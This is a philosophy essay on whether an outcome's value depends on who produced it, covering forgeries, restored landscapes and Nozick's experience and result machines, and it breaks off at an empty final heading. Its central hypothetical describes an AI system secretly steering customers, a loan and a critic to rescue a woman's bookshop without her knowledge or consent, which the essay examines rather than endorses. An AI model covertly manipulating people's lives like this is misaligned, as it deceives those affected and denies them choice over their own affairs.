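# Does the Value of an Outcome Depend on Who or What Produced It?

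## What exactly is being asked?

Whether the value of an outcome depends on who or what produced it is a question in value theory, the part of philosophy concerned with what is good and why. An outcome here is a state of affairs, an object or a stretch of someone's life, considered as the result of what led to it. Everyday judgements about this vary. Most people would rather own a painting than a perfect copy of it, but almost nobody cares which of two bakers made a loaf if their loaves are identical. Artificial intelligence has added a case once found mostly in stories about gods and secret benefactors. This is hidden direction, in which an agent steers an outcome without the people concerned knowing that it had any part in it. If the outcome is good and they later find out, was it worth less than they thought?

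### Ana's bookshop

Imagine that Ana owns a bookshop a few weeks from closing. Over three years she changes the stock, opens on Sundays, starts a reading group and learns to keep proper accounts, and the shop becomes profitable. Then she learns that an AI system had steered customers to her through its reading suggestions, timed a loan offer to reach her in the week she was about to give up the lease, and prompted a local critic to visit, who wrote a favourable review. Suppose that the customers liked the books, the loan was fair and the review was sincere. Suppose too that the shop needed both the system and Ana's work to survive.

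To say that the secretly assisted profit is worth less, we need something to compare it with. The useful comparison is with much the same three years and the same bank balance, reached in another way, and four variants of the case describe other ways. Comparing the profit with the shop closing doesn't settle the question, since nearly everyone, including Ana, would choose the assisted profit over bankruptcy.

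| Variant | What differs from the main case | Factor it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Open help | Ana knows about the AI system from the start | Concealment |
| The rich aunt | A relative does the secret steering | Kind of agent |
| Luck | Customers, loan and review all arrive by chance | Agency at all |
| Ana never finds out | The system steers in secret and the secret keeps | Learning |

The comparisons are less clean than they look in the table. Luck removes both the agent and the concealment, so someone who objects to the steering but not to luck still has to consider open help to find out which of the two bothers them. Open help gives Ana a chance to refuse, which changes her choices as well as her knowledge. The aunt presumably loves her, so if you find the aunt easier to accept than the AI system, you may be responding to the love and not to the fact that she is human. An aunt who acted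 only for financial gain would be a better control. The cleanest comparison is probably the variant in which Ana never finds out, because if something is still wrong in that case, her reaction to the news cannot be the cause.

### What might be lost

Suppose Ana says that the discovery has spoiled her success. She could mean several things, and they come apart.

She may be worried about later benefits. The shop might fail once the system stops. Or she may have been about to borrow for a second branch, relying on figures from the first that misled her and the bank about how many people walk in unprompted. These are real risks, but they lie in the future and may never materialize if the regulars keep coming.

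Or she may mean her feelings. The review hung in a frame above the till, and now she can't look at it with any pleasure. She lost that pleasure only because she found out.

On most views, Ana's well-being is a separate matter. It is how good her life is for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for* the painting. The encyclopedia's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a villain in excellent health. His health is good for him, but one can accept that and still deny that it is a good thing, or even call it a bad one.

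That leaves the worth of the shop's success itself, as distinct from the good it does Ana. If a booksellers' association had given her a prize for the turnaround of the year and the jury then learned about the system, the jurors might decide that the prize had been a mistake without thinking that Ana's life had got worse. Welfarists would not count this as a separate loss, because they hold that well-being is the only value, so a drop in the worth of the success matters only if it makes somebody's life worse. Conversely, G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" made no sense as a separate notion, and that all I can mean by it is that the thing I get is good or that my getting it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumes what he set out to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluation we want to make. That reply seems fair, and welfarists need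 to argue for their view too, so it is safer to begin with both kinds of value than to rule one out by definition.

Whether the AI system acted wrongly is a separate question from all of the above. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996, first published in 1983) sorts the values that concern moral philosophers into the rightness of actions and institutions, the goodness of things such as objects, purposes and lives, and the moral worth of characters and deeds. The question about Ana's shop is about goodness. A system that read her private letters to time the loan would have wronged her even if her life and her shop were just as good as before. Conversely, a system might have had a decent excuse for its secrecy, such as that an announcement would have scared off the lender and cost her staff their jobs, and the success might still be worth less because of the secrecy. For the same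 reason, showing that an act benefits someone does not show that it is permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and a person can hold very demanding views about what is good for people while forbidding anyone to interfere in their lives for their own good.

### Intrinsic, final and instrumental value

Something has instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and intrinsic value if it is valuable because of its internal properties alone.

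Korsgaard separated the last two, which most philosophers had long treated as one by taking "intrinsic" to be the opposite of "instrumental". Whether we value a thing as an end or as a means is a different question from whether its value comes from the thing itself or from outside it. In her examples, people choose mink coats, handsome china and enamelled frying pans partly for their own sakes, but only if they are useful, and their usefulness depends on how they fit into someone's life.

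Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, define the terms more precisely. They count a thing's relations to its own parts among its internal properties, so having four seats is an internal property of a car, while having once belonged to someone famous is an external one. They then argue that some final values are not intrinsic, meaning that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to things outside it, including its maker. Tucker contests this in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denying that the usual examples have final value at all.

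Whether final value must be intrinsic matters for Ana's case. Moore's test for intrinsic value is to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether it would still be good. Applied to the shop as it stands at the end of the third year, with its shelves, stock and money in the bank, the test gives the same result whether an AI system, an aunt or luck brought the customers in, because the shop's internal properties are the same. So if final value had to be intrinsic, and the shop were the thing being assessed, its origin could make no difference to its final value and most of the puzzle would be solved. The puzzle remains if history can contribute to the shop's final value, or if the thing to assess is larger than the shop, such as the whole three years of Ana's life, including the steering.

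### Origin as evidence, and origin as part of the good

People care where things come from for two quite different reasons, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Origin plays an evidential role when it matters only as a sign of some other property. Once you can check that property directly, origin stops mattering. For example, if a box of tablets carries a respected manufacturer's label but somebody filled it in a garage, you have good reason to be alarmed, because the manufacturer's name was your evidence that the tablets contained the right drug in the right dose. If a laboratory then finds the tablets identical to the real ones in every respect, they have the same medical value, though there may still be someone to prosecute for the fake label.

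Origin matters in a different way for a signed letter from a friend. The letter reaches you in a bad month, and you keep it. Years later you discover that a well-meaning acquaintance wrote it and copied your friend's signature. You can confirm that every word is as kind as you remember and that the advice was sound, but you still don't have what you thought you had. Here origin plays a constitutive role, meaning that it is part of what makes the thing good. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) describes mementos this way, as things that connect us to someone we care about, and says we value that connection in its own right.

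Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, discusses a man who values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He does not value it as a means, since he does not care, or does not only care, about its effects. Nor does he value it for its own sake; he values it for the sake of the marriage. The letter could likewise be precious for the sake of the friendship. So a constitutive role for origin does not by itself establish that the letter has *final* value, but it does establish that someone can care about a thing's source without treating the source as a clue to quality, which is what matters for Ana.

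The two cases suggest a rough test, which is to hold every other property fixed and see whether the origin still makes a difference. By this test, some of what troubles Ana is not about origin itself. If she worries that the profits are poor evidence of her judgement as a bookseller, a good year with the system switched off should reassure her. If she has that good year and is still troubled about the first three years, her trouble is either the kind found in the letter case or a mistake, and the test can't show which. The test also needs care because we are rarely sure that everything else is fixed, and we can mistake a suspicion about hidden defects for a principled objection to the source.

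### What theories of well-being imply for Ana

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, following *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The families imply different answers in Ana's case, and those answers differ most in the variant where she never finds out.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On their view, if Ana never finds out, she has lost nothing, because her three years felt exactly as they would have if luck had brought her the same customers, loan and review. If she does find out, her only loss is the unhappiness that follows. This implies, slightly awkwardly, that the person who tells her harms her and the system does not. Redefining pleasure does not make the deception itself matter. Parfit describes a version called Preference-Hedonism, on which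 an experience is pleasant to the extent that the person having it wants it. On that theory, it is better for me to believe that nobody is deceiving me, whether or not the belief is true. Many philosophers resist this conclusion, usually because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies whatever experiences one likes.

Desire theories say that a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the person's desires, so the answer depends on what Ana wanted. If she wanted the shop to stay open, she got what she wanted in every variant. If she wanted to rescue it herself, that desire arguably went unfulfilled in the main case from the day the system began to steer, long before she heard about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about wanting to write a great novel, a desire that the mere experience of writing one would not satisfy.

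Not every fulfilled desire makes a person's life go better. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, strongly wanting him to be cured, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. Parfit therefore turns to the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. His example is an exile who tried hard to be a good parent and can never learn how the children fared. Their lives go badly, partly because of the exile's mistakes. On the Success Theory, this makes the exile's life worse, even though the exile never finds out. Ana, in her ignorance, is in a similar position, except that the thing she cared about did well and only her part in it is in doubt.

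Parfit also thinks that desires about the shape of one's life should count, and that adding up every passing desire gives the wrong result. If we added them up, I could benefit you by making you crave a harmless, joyless drug every morning and always supplying it, because each morning would add another strong, satisfied desire. So for Ana, three years of small satisfied wishes, such as a full till on a Saturday or a good December, do not automatically outweigh a settled wish to have made the place work. But if she has no such wish and doesn't mind when she hears about the system, then she has lost nothing according to desire theories, however strongly her friends feel on her behalf.

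Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of bad things includes deception and manipulation, so if the system did either to Ana, that made her life worse, even if she doesn't mind or never finds out. The Success Theory can agree that deception is bad for her, but because she doesn't want to be deceived. A list theorist would say she doesn't want it because it is bad. The two theories can therefore disagree about whether deception is bad for Ana if she doesn't mind it.

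But the list doesn't imply that Ana's three years were entirely bad for her. It isn't obvious that the system deceived her, since it tells her nothing false in the story. Parfit's good things also include rational activity and the development of one's abilities, and Ana did learn to keep accounts, whatever she discovers about the customers. It is harder to say whether she also achieved something.

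Parfit declines to choose, but he ends by sketching a combined view, on which it is good for a person to be engaged in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to be. Either half alone would have little or no value. If that is right, finding out could do more than spoil Ana's mood. If she stopped caring about the shop, her days there would no longer be good for her in the way they were, even if she did the same work just as well.

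## Can a thing's origin be part of its value?

Theories of well-being deal with what the shop's success does for Ana. Whether the success itself could be worth less because of its history depends on a more general dispute over whether anything can be valuable for its own sake partly because of where it came from. Moore held that a thing's value for its own sake depends only on its internal properties, so anything exactly like it must be equally valuable. On his view, a perfect copy of a painting is as good as the original, and people who pay more for the original are paying for something else, such as its resale value.

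### Moore's test

Moore's test, which asks whether a thing would still be good if nothing else existed, seems to support him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument Moore made against hedonism. He compared a world that contains only pleasure with one that has slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, and found it absurd to prefer the world of pure pleasure.

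Isolation is useful for assessing pleasure because it removes consequences, so nobody can credit pleasure with the value of what it leads to. But it also removes origins. If we imagine a painting alone in the universe, we leave out the painter, along with any value the painter contributed to it. We can therefore use the test to judge what a thing is worth without its history, but it gives us no reason to think that the history is worthless.

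Another traditional argument gives Moore less support than it seems to. According to this argument, helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it brings them pleasure, but such a chain must eventually end in something that is simply good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that the chain may have to end in something valuable for its own sake, but they point out that the argument doesn't require this value to come from the thing's internal properties.

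They also reject one argument against Moore, which holds that a thing's value must depend on something outside it because nothing would have value if nobody cared about anything. They draw a comparison with chess, where the positions of the pieces make a move legal, although human convention makes those positions matter. Similarly, our desires might give a thing its value even if every feature we value it *for* is internal to it. To refute Moore, we need a case in which we value a thing for a feature that lies outside it.

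### The coat, the pen and the dress

Three such cases are so familiar that Tucker named his paper after them. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat, which is useful, but which its admirers would not swap for a plastic parka that kept the cold out better. Shelly Kagan's is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. It will never be that useful again, but Kagan suggests that the world would lose something of value if somebody destroyed it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add a dress of Princess Diana's, which they say is valuable just because it belonged to her.

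The coat is a weak example of value that depends on origin. It matters for its use, and a mink coat that appeared out of thin air would be just as warm. The pen and the dress are better examples, because a second pen from the same box would not have the value Kagan has in mind.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree that the wish for a connection to Diana may explain how people came to value the dress, but deny that people must therefore value it only as a means to that connection. They compare the dress to John O'Neill's example of a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it. These people would still value the wilderness if no one could visit it, so its value for them can't consist in the contact they get from it.

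### Could the value belong to a fact instead?

A defender of Moore can accept these examples and assign the value to the fact that *a dress which belonged to Diana exists*, rather than to the dress itself. Her ownership is external to the dress but internal to that fact, so the value would still depend on internal properties.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that this gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is good. They also doubt that people who treasure the dress think its existence makes the world better. These people may think only that it would be bad to destroy it. It is also hard to say which fact is supposed to be good. It might be that the dress exists, that it continues to exist now that we have it, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested to them that it might be the fact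 that the dress belonged to Diana, but it would be odd to think it good that this particular dress belonged to her.

One reason to reduce the value of things to the value of states of affairs is that values are easier to add up if they all belong to the same sort of thing. A more serious reason is that many philosophers connect value with preference, and we prefer states of affairs. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers *eating* the apple, or having it. But we also cherish, protect and admire things themselves. If some values warrant those responses, then the dress can have value that doesn't reduce to the value of a fact about it.

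That reply seems to me only partly right as a defence of origin, because origin doesn't need defending. Even if the reduction works, the valuable fact still involves Diana, and the fact that an exact copy of her dress exists is a different and presumably less valuable fact. The two sides disagree about whether the value belongs to the dress or the fact, but both can say that a copy would be worse. Moore's principle makes origin irrelevant only if we apply it to the object alone.

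### Tucker's objection

Tucker objects to the examples on different grounds. He identifies three accounts of what their defenders mean by final value. On the first, final value is value that does not derive from the value of something else. On the second, a thing has final value if we can fittingly care about it for its own sake. On the third, a thing must add to the value of the world directly, not through some other good. He argues that the pen, the dress and the coat lack final value on all three accounts.

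Kagan says that if the pen has final value, this is mostly or entirely because of the job it once did. But that job was valuable because of the value of what it brought about. If A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C. So the pen is valuable because what it brought about is valuable, and it would be fitting to care about the pen only because it is fitting to care about that result. The same reasoning applies to the coat, which owes its value partly to its usefulness. The dress needs an extra step, since Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention only that Diana owned it. Tucker argues that if she had been a villain, the value of the dress would have been different, so it must depend on the value of her life and actions.

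Tucker objects to relaxing the definition so that a thing has final value as long as its value doesn't derive *entirely* from something else. Under that definition, Tucker argues, a kitchen knife would qualify, because its usefulness depends on its shape as well as on the value of what we do with it.

He thinks these things have sentimental value, by which he means that they can stir people's feelings. He doesn't think this unimportant, but it is value *for* the people whose feelings are involved, whereas final value is supposed to be impartial. Lincoln's pen seems to have impartial value only because Lincoln moves so many people.

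The objection is a good one against relics. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen leave themselves open to it when they write that the value of such a thing comes from the importance of another thing. But something can be important without being good. Another of their examples, which Tucker groups with the rest, is a gun from the battle of Verdun. The battle was a catastrophe, so it is hard to see the gun's value as goodness passed on from the battle.

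Tucker also concedes in a footnote that it is unclear how to apply his argument to O'Neill's untouched forest. If being untouched contributes to the forest's value, that contribution doesn't derive from the value of something else, as it would if the forest were valuable because it once belonged to somebody admirable. Tucker is confident that there is some other way to deal with such cases but doesn't offer one.

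### The mined dunes

In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot responded to mining companies' argument that conservationists have no reason to object to mining if the company can put everything back afterwards. Australia's deputy prime minister had suggested that sand-mining on Fraser Island could resume once the public was better informed about how the land would be reclaimed.

1. A company wants to clear and mine some dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. Everyone agrees that the dunes are valuable quite apart from their usefulness. The company promises to restore them, and we suppose that it succeeds so well that even a close inspection reveals no trace of the mine.
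2. If the value of the dunes consisted only in what is there now, such as the plants, the animals and the shape of the land, the restored dunes would be worth as much as the old ones.
3. We don't judge works of art like that. Suppose the council needs to lay sewerage pipes under a sculpture in your garden that is too fragile to move, and offers a replica that no expert could tell from the original. You would not regard the replica as full compensation. Nor would an exact replica of a lost Vermeer satisfy you if somebody had promised you a Vermeer.
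4. A thing's history can also spoil it. You treasure a delicate, beautiful carving, and then learn that the carver's material was the bone of a person whom somebody killed to get it. The carving hasn't changed, but you now think that your earlier valuation was mistaken.
5. So the process that brought a thing into being can help to explain its value.
6. Part of what makes wild dunes valuable is that they are natural, meaning that human activity has not modified them, and that they have an unbroken connection with the past.
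7. Restoration cannot give that history back. The company therefore returns something less valuable than it took.

Elliot limits this conclusion. He doesn't think that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural. He allows that enriching a barren landscape may be good, and that other considerations may justify the mine. He also thinks a restored forest still has a great deal of value, far more than a plastic one that fooled its visitors. *Historical Environmental Values* (Scoville, 2013) explains that by 1997 Elliot was describing origin as something that adds value without necessarily being valuable on its own. On this view, a natural history can make a good forest better without making a disease good.

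He also insists that the loss doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. If a thief swaps your Vermeer for a perfect replica, you have lost something valuable even if you enjoy the replica for the rest of your life, because you value having a painting by Vermeer and no longer have one.

The steps are not equally strong, and the carving shows less than it seems to. It is horrible because someone committed murder to make it, and we may recoil from it out of respect for the victim, or because keeping it feels like complicity. Neither reason applies to a botanist replanting a dune. The carving does support the general claim that history can matter, but objecting to something because its origin was wrongful is different from objecting to it because its origin was artificial.

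Another of Elliot's examples mixes two roles of origin, as part of a thing's value and as a clue to its other features. He had long admired a stand of tall, straight, evenly spaced mountain ash until he learned that people had planted it to replace a forest lost to fire. The planting explained the uniformity, and he came to value the trees less. But a uniform forest may be less interesting however it began, in which case its origin was partly a clue to something visible. One reason he gives for preferring real forests is that a trained eye might always detect the fake. That reason can't apply to his dunes example, where he asks us to assume that nobody could tell the difference.

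### Restoration without deception

Losin (1986), in a review of *Faking Nature*, objects that forging and faking are kinds of deception, whereas restoration deceives nobody. Losin thinks Elliot could not have made his case if he had written "reproduction" or "facsimile" instead, and suggests a better comparison would be restoring the Sistine Chapel ceiling, which nobody regards as forgery.

This criticism of the title is fair, but the argument can be made without the word "fake". In the sculpture example, the council engineer openly tells you that he will destroy the sculpture and that you will get a replica, and you still have reason to object.

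Losin's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that an origin isn't necessarily valuable just because people value it. If I see my desk, it follows that my desk is visible, but if I desire something, it doesn't follow that it is desirable. Elliot's examples are mostly reports of how he, or people like him, would react. Even if every experiment found that people rate a picture lower on learning that an AI made it, it wouldn't follow that the picture's origin makes it less valuable.

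Still, it isn't clear what else anyone could start from. We believe that pleasure is good and pain bad largely because they seem so when we think about them carefully, and Moore's own test relies on judgements of this kind. So the reactions are some evidence, stronger if we can explain what is good about the origin and weaker if we can't. Elliot's explanation for the dunes is that we value wild places partly because they represent a world outside our dominion. His paper offers little else to persuade someone who doesn't see the appeal of that.

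Losin also asks why human activity should count as unnatural, given that humans are part of nature. Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l’art ou contrefaire la nature*, is willing to grant Elliot the distinction but argues that his conclusion still doesn't follow. He separates restoration offered as an excuse for doing damage from restoration that repairs past damage. The first may resemble forgery, but the second is more like repairing a damaged painting.

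If the middle panel of a great three-panel painting were damaged in a lorry crash and carefully repaired, Light thinks the painting would still be the original, because its value belongs to the whole work. If we assessed each panel separately, we would have no good reason not to assess each brushstroke separately too. A restored patch of land that connects two wild areas might likewise share in the value of the whole.

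But Light then extends the comparison in a way that weakens his case. In 1972 a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer, and the Vatican rebuilt the missing parts using a plaster cast. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that a work loses its standing as an original when restorers add new pieces, but not when they clean it or reattach its own fragments. Light agrees, and says that the *Pietà* is now a combined work by Michelangelo and the curator. Most ecological restoration also adds new material, so Light concedes that even well-meant restoration of that sort cannot have the same value as original nature. He suggests, however, that the difference may be one of degree, since natural processes carry out much of the restoration once people have restarted them.

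Light ends up considering origin in more detail than Elliot does. He imagines a curator who makes a cast of the *Pietà* in advance so that he can knock off the nose and get the statue through a door. The repaired statue might look exactly like the original, but its history makes it much more objectionable. Light objects that Elliot considers all these details when he judges art, but considers only whether humans were involved when he judges land. In a book with O'Neill and Alan Holland, Light argues that human history can also give a place value. Scoville gives the example of crop varieties that farming communities have developed and kept alive over generations. Elliot's critics have therefore weakened his claim about wilderness much more than his claim about origin.

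### What is wrong with a perfect forgery?

Art shows more clearly what an origin might contribute. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, whom critics had ignored, forged a Vermeer so successfully that a leading authority called it Vermeer's masterpiece. He painted more than a dozen forgeries and confessed only when accused of selling a national treasure to the enemy. The confession didn't change the paint on the canvases, so why should anyone think less of the pictures?

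Alfred Lessing, in *What is Wrong with a Forgery?*, argued that there is no aesthetic reason to value an artwork less after learning it is a forgery. The discovery changes the price and the history books, but it doesn't change anything we can see. The novelist Arthur Koestler similarly thought that people who want an original but have no interest in a copy they can't tell apart from it are at best confused and at worst snobs.

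Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, replies with a story about a piano recording. Smith is listening to Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* and is dazzled by the speed and accuracy. Jones then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape, and Smith loses his enthusiasm. Dutton doesn't think this makes Smith a snob, because Smith had been admiring something he thought a person had done with ten fingers, not only a sequence of sounds.

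According to Dutton, every work of art, even a painting, is the result of a performance in which somebody solved problems with limited means. Painters in fifteenth-century Italy had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonize. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi covered up the robe altogether. You can enjoy the colours without knowing this, but you will miss what the painters achieved. If an object that looks carved turns out to be driftwood, you can still call it jagged or graceful, but not witty.

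On this view, a forgery is bad because it misrepresents an achievement, and the wrong name on the label matters less. Dutton describes a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed beforehand. The music is entirely his own, but the audience is wrong about what he has done. Conversely, if a decent stanza by Keats turned out to be Shelley's, our view of the achievement might hardly change.

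Honesty about who made a work can also undo much of the damage done by misrepresenting it. If the record sleeve credited the engineers, Smith might come to admire their skill. Dutton says that van Meegeren's achievement was far from negligible. That achievement was to imitate a seventeenth-century style in the twentieth century, which is not what Vermeer did.

Dutton goes further and claims that someone who thinks forgery makes no difference is attacking the idea of art. A follower of Lessing could reply that he is interested in how pictures look and is happy to give up the word "art". Dutton only needs to say that a painting can be good in two ways, as something to look at and as something a person has done. A perfect forgery is as good to look at as the original, but it is worth less overall if the achievement behind it is smaller, and no improvement in the copying could remove that loss.

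### The espresso

The best argument against giving weight to origins comes from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers usually think that knowledge is better than a belief that merely happens to be true. Reliabilists hold that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, such as good eyesight or a sound memory. In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, Zagzebski asks why a reliable source should make a true belief any better.

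A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good. A tap that reliably drips isn't good, because nobody wants the drips. The machine's reliability is valuable only because the espresso is, so it can't make the espresso more valuable. A good cup is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and no worse if the machine usually makes bad espresso.

Zagzebski extends the point beyond reliability, arguing that the value of a cause does not automatically pass to its effect. If the machine is valuable in some other way, such as by being a beautiful antique, the coffee is still no better. The coffee also doesn't taste better if we give the machine credit for making it.

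If a wise and benevolent ruler and a lucky fool leave a country with the same full granaries, the grain is equally good. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers that a product is better because its source is good. Tucker's objection to the relics is partly similar, since he also asks how one thing's value could become an independent value in another.

But the word "automatically" matters, because Zagzebski says explicitly that a cause can sometimes confer value on its effect. Her example is a motive and an act. Visiting a sick friend out of affection is a better act than making the same visit in the hope of an inheritance. The motive is part of what the visit is, whereas a coffee machine is separate from the coffee it makes. Her solution to the puzzle about knowledge is that knowing is related to the knower as an act is to an agent, so the knower can deserve credit for reaching the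 truth. In a footnote, she mentions another possibility, that the whole process has value, including the true belief at the end.

This makes it possible to accept both the espresso argument and Dutton's account of forgery. Zagzebski also says that a fascinating book is no worse for having an unreliable author, which seems to conflict with Dutton's account, but reliability is different from achievement. A writer who has produced nine bad novels and one superb one is unreliable, yet the superb one is no less of an achievement. Dutton claims that when we admire the novel, we are partly admiring the act of writing it.

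### Telling the two apart

To tell whether a good is like the espresso or like the painting, we can imagine someone who has an exact substitute for it and knows the whole truth about where the substitute came from. Setting aside its price, its effects and any doubts about its quality, we then ask what is missing. If the only answer is that the substitute came from somewhere else, or from a worse source, the good is like the espresso. If the substitute lacks something good that *includes* the process, such as a feat or a gift from a friend, the good is like the painting.

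The test needs its second half because it is easy to build an origin into a description. If I say that I value "bread from the baker on the corner", no other baker's loaf will fit. But I have only described my preference unless I can explain what is good about the bread coming from him, for example that he baked it for my birthday.

The test sorts ways of being good, and one object can be good in several ways.

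| What we value | What an exact substitute would lack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An espresso, as a drink | Nothing | Like the espresso |
| The Liszt recording, as sound | Nothing | Like the espresso |
| The Liszt recording, as piano playing | The pianist's feat | Like the painting |
| A Vermeer, as colours on a canvas | Nothing | Like the espresso |
| A Vermeer, as Vermeer's work | What Vermeer did in painting it | Like the painting |
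| The dunes, as a habitat | Nothing, if the restoration succeeds | Like the espresso |
| The dunes, as wilderness | A history free of human control | Disputed |

The dunes remain a disputed case because nobody made them, so Dutton's explanation in terms of achievement doesn't apply. Elliot himself says that nature is not a work of art. He has to rely on the value of a world that we didn't make, which some people feel strongly and others not at all. The espresso argument doesn't refute him, since he doesn't treat the dunes as the output of a good machine, but to answer it he has to say what their history adds.

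Whether it matters who made an espresso can depend on the setting. In a competition, the judges have a reason to care whether the barista made her own entry, even if a cup from the machine next door would taste the same. Ana's bank balance is like an espresso in an ordinary café, and the money is no worse for having come through an AI system. Having rescued the shop herself would be more like the winning entry, because it would matter that she was the one who did it.

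## What does the experience machine show?

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the usual objection to the hedonists' view that Ana loses nothing as long as the steering stays secret. For about thirty-five years, most philosophers treated it as a refutation of hedonism. Then a few began asking students whether they would use the machine, and the answers varied a good deal with the wording of the question.

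### Nozick's argument

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you are actually floating in a tank. You choose your next two years from a large library of experiences, come out for ten minutes or ten hours, and choose again. While inside, you think that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

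Nozick expects you to refuse. Written out as an argument against hedonism, the passage goes roughly like this:

1. If hedonism is true, only how your life feels from the inside makes it better or worse for you.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than the life you would otherwise have.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for you.
4. Most people would refuse to plug in, even after setting aside their duties to others and any doubts about whether the machine works.
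5. The best explanation of their refusal is that something besides experience matters to how well a life goes.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

Some philosophers have resisted step 2. Bramble argued in 2016 that artificial intelligence was too primitive to supply the pleasures of love and friendship, but this changes the story, in which the machine supplies them perfectly. Step 5 is more open to attack. Losin's point against Elliot applies here too, because reality isn't valuable just because most people value it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes. So the argument has to be that the value of reality is the best explanation of why people refuse the machine, and a rival explanation could undermine it.

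Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). In this version, friendly beings from another galaxy run it, you enter for the rest of your life, and you forget that you chose to. He also made the question more exact by asking whether a life in the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, rather than whether it would be better than a life of torture. You can therefore prefer the machine to years of chronic pain and still reject hedonism.

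Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. First, we want to actually write a novel or make a friend, not just feel as if we are. Second, we care what kind of people we are, and there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave, kind or witty. Third, the machine confines us to a reality that people have made, and many of us want contact with something deeper.

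None of these reasons easily supports a complaint on Ana's behalf. She actually opened on Sundays, she became someone who can keep accounts, and her customers are real. Anyone who thinks the AI system took something from her would have to argue from a different machine, which Nozick describes near the end of the passage.

### The result machine

Nozick saw that a further machine could be designed to meet each of his reasons. To meet the objection that a person in a tank has no character, he imagines a transformation machine, which turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be. Surely, he says, nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine. To meet the objection that you make no difference to the world, he imagines a result machine, "which produces in the world any result you would produce" and adds your share to whatever people do jointly.

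He says almost nothing more about how it works. *The Experience Machine*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, links its results to what you seem to do in the tank. Suppose that in the tank you seem to spend ten years setting up a clinic in a town that has none. The machine sets up the clinic in that town, with real nurses and real patients who recover. If all we wanted from reality were to have an effect on it, you would have nothing to complain about.

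Nozick still objects. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines, and he suggests that perhaps we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality". This describes two desires, one to live actively and one to be in contact with reality. Kraut (2024) includes both in his summary of Nozick, in which people in the machine are passive consumers of experience and are also cut off from the real world. A person can have one without the other. A prisoner who watches the street from his window is in contact with reality but does very little, while a man who believes he is Napoleon is out of touch with reality but may still write his own poems.

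In 1989 Nozick partly reconnected authorship and contact with reality. He wrote that we want particular kinds of contact with reality, including exploring it, responding to it, altering it and creating something new, and that we also want our own free choosing to be real. Authorship then becomes one kind of contact among several. I don't object to that classification, but it makes it easy to overlook that someone might have plenty of the other kinds and lack authorship, which is roughly Ana's worry.

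Hidden direction by an AI system is only partly like the result machine, but it is closer to that than to the experience machine because its results are real. Ana's shop exists, people take the books home and read them, and most of what she believes about the place is true. She was wrong mainly about how much she contributed to its recovery.

| | Experience machine | Result machine | Ana's shop |
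|---|---|---|---|
| Are the results real? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the person do the work? | No | No | Some of it |
| Could the person have got the result alone? | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Did the person agree to the arrangement? | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana is better placed than the user of the result machine in one way, because she spent three years working, but worse placed in two others. The result machine produces only what its user would have produced, so the clinic reflects what the user is capable of, whereas the system gave Ana a result that was beyond her. She also never agreed to any of it.

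The result machine doesn't isolate the effect of authorship either. If we read the example as leaving you floating in the tank, you may dislike the tank rather than the machine's role in producing the result. Nozick also says that it would be disturbing for machines to live our lives for us, but he doesn't argue that it would be bad, and he explicitly declines to pursue the details.

### Would people plug in?

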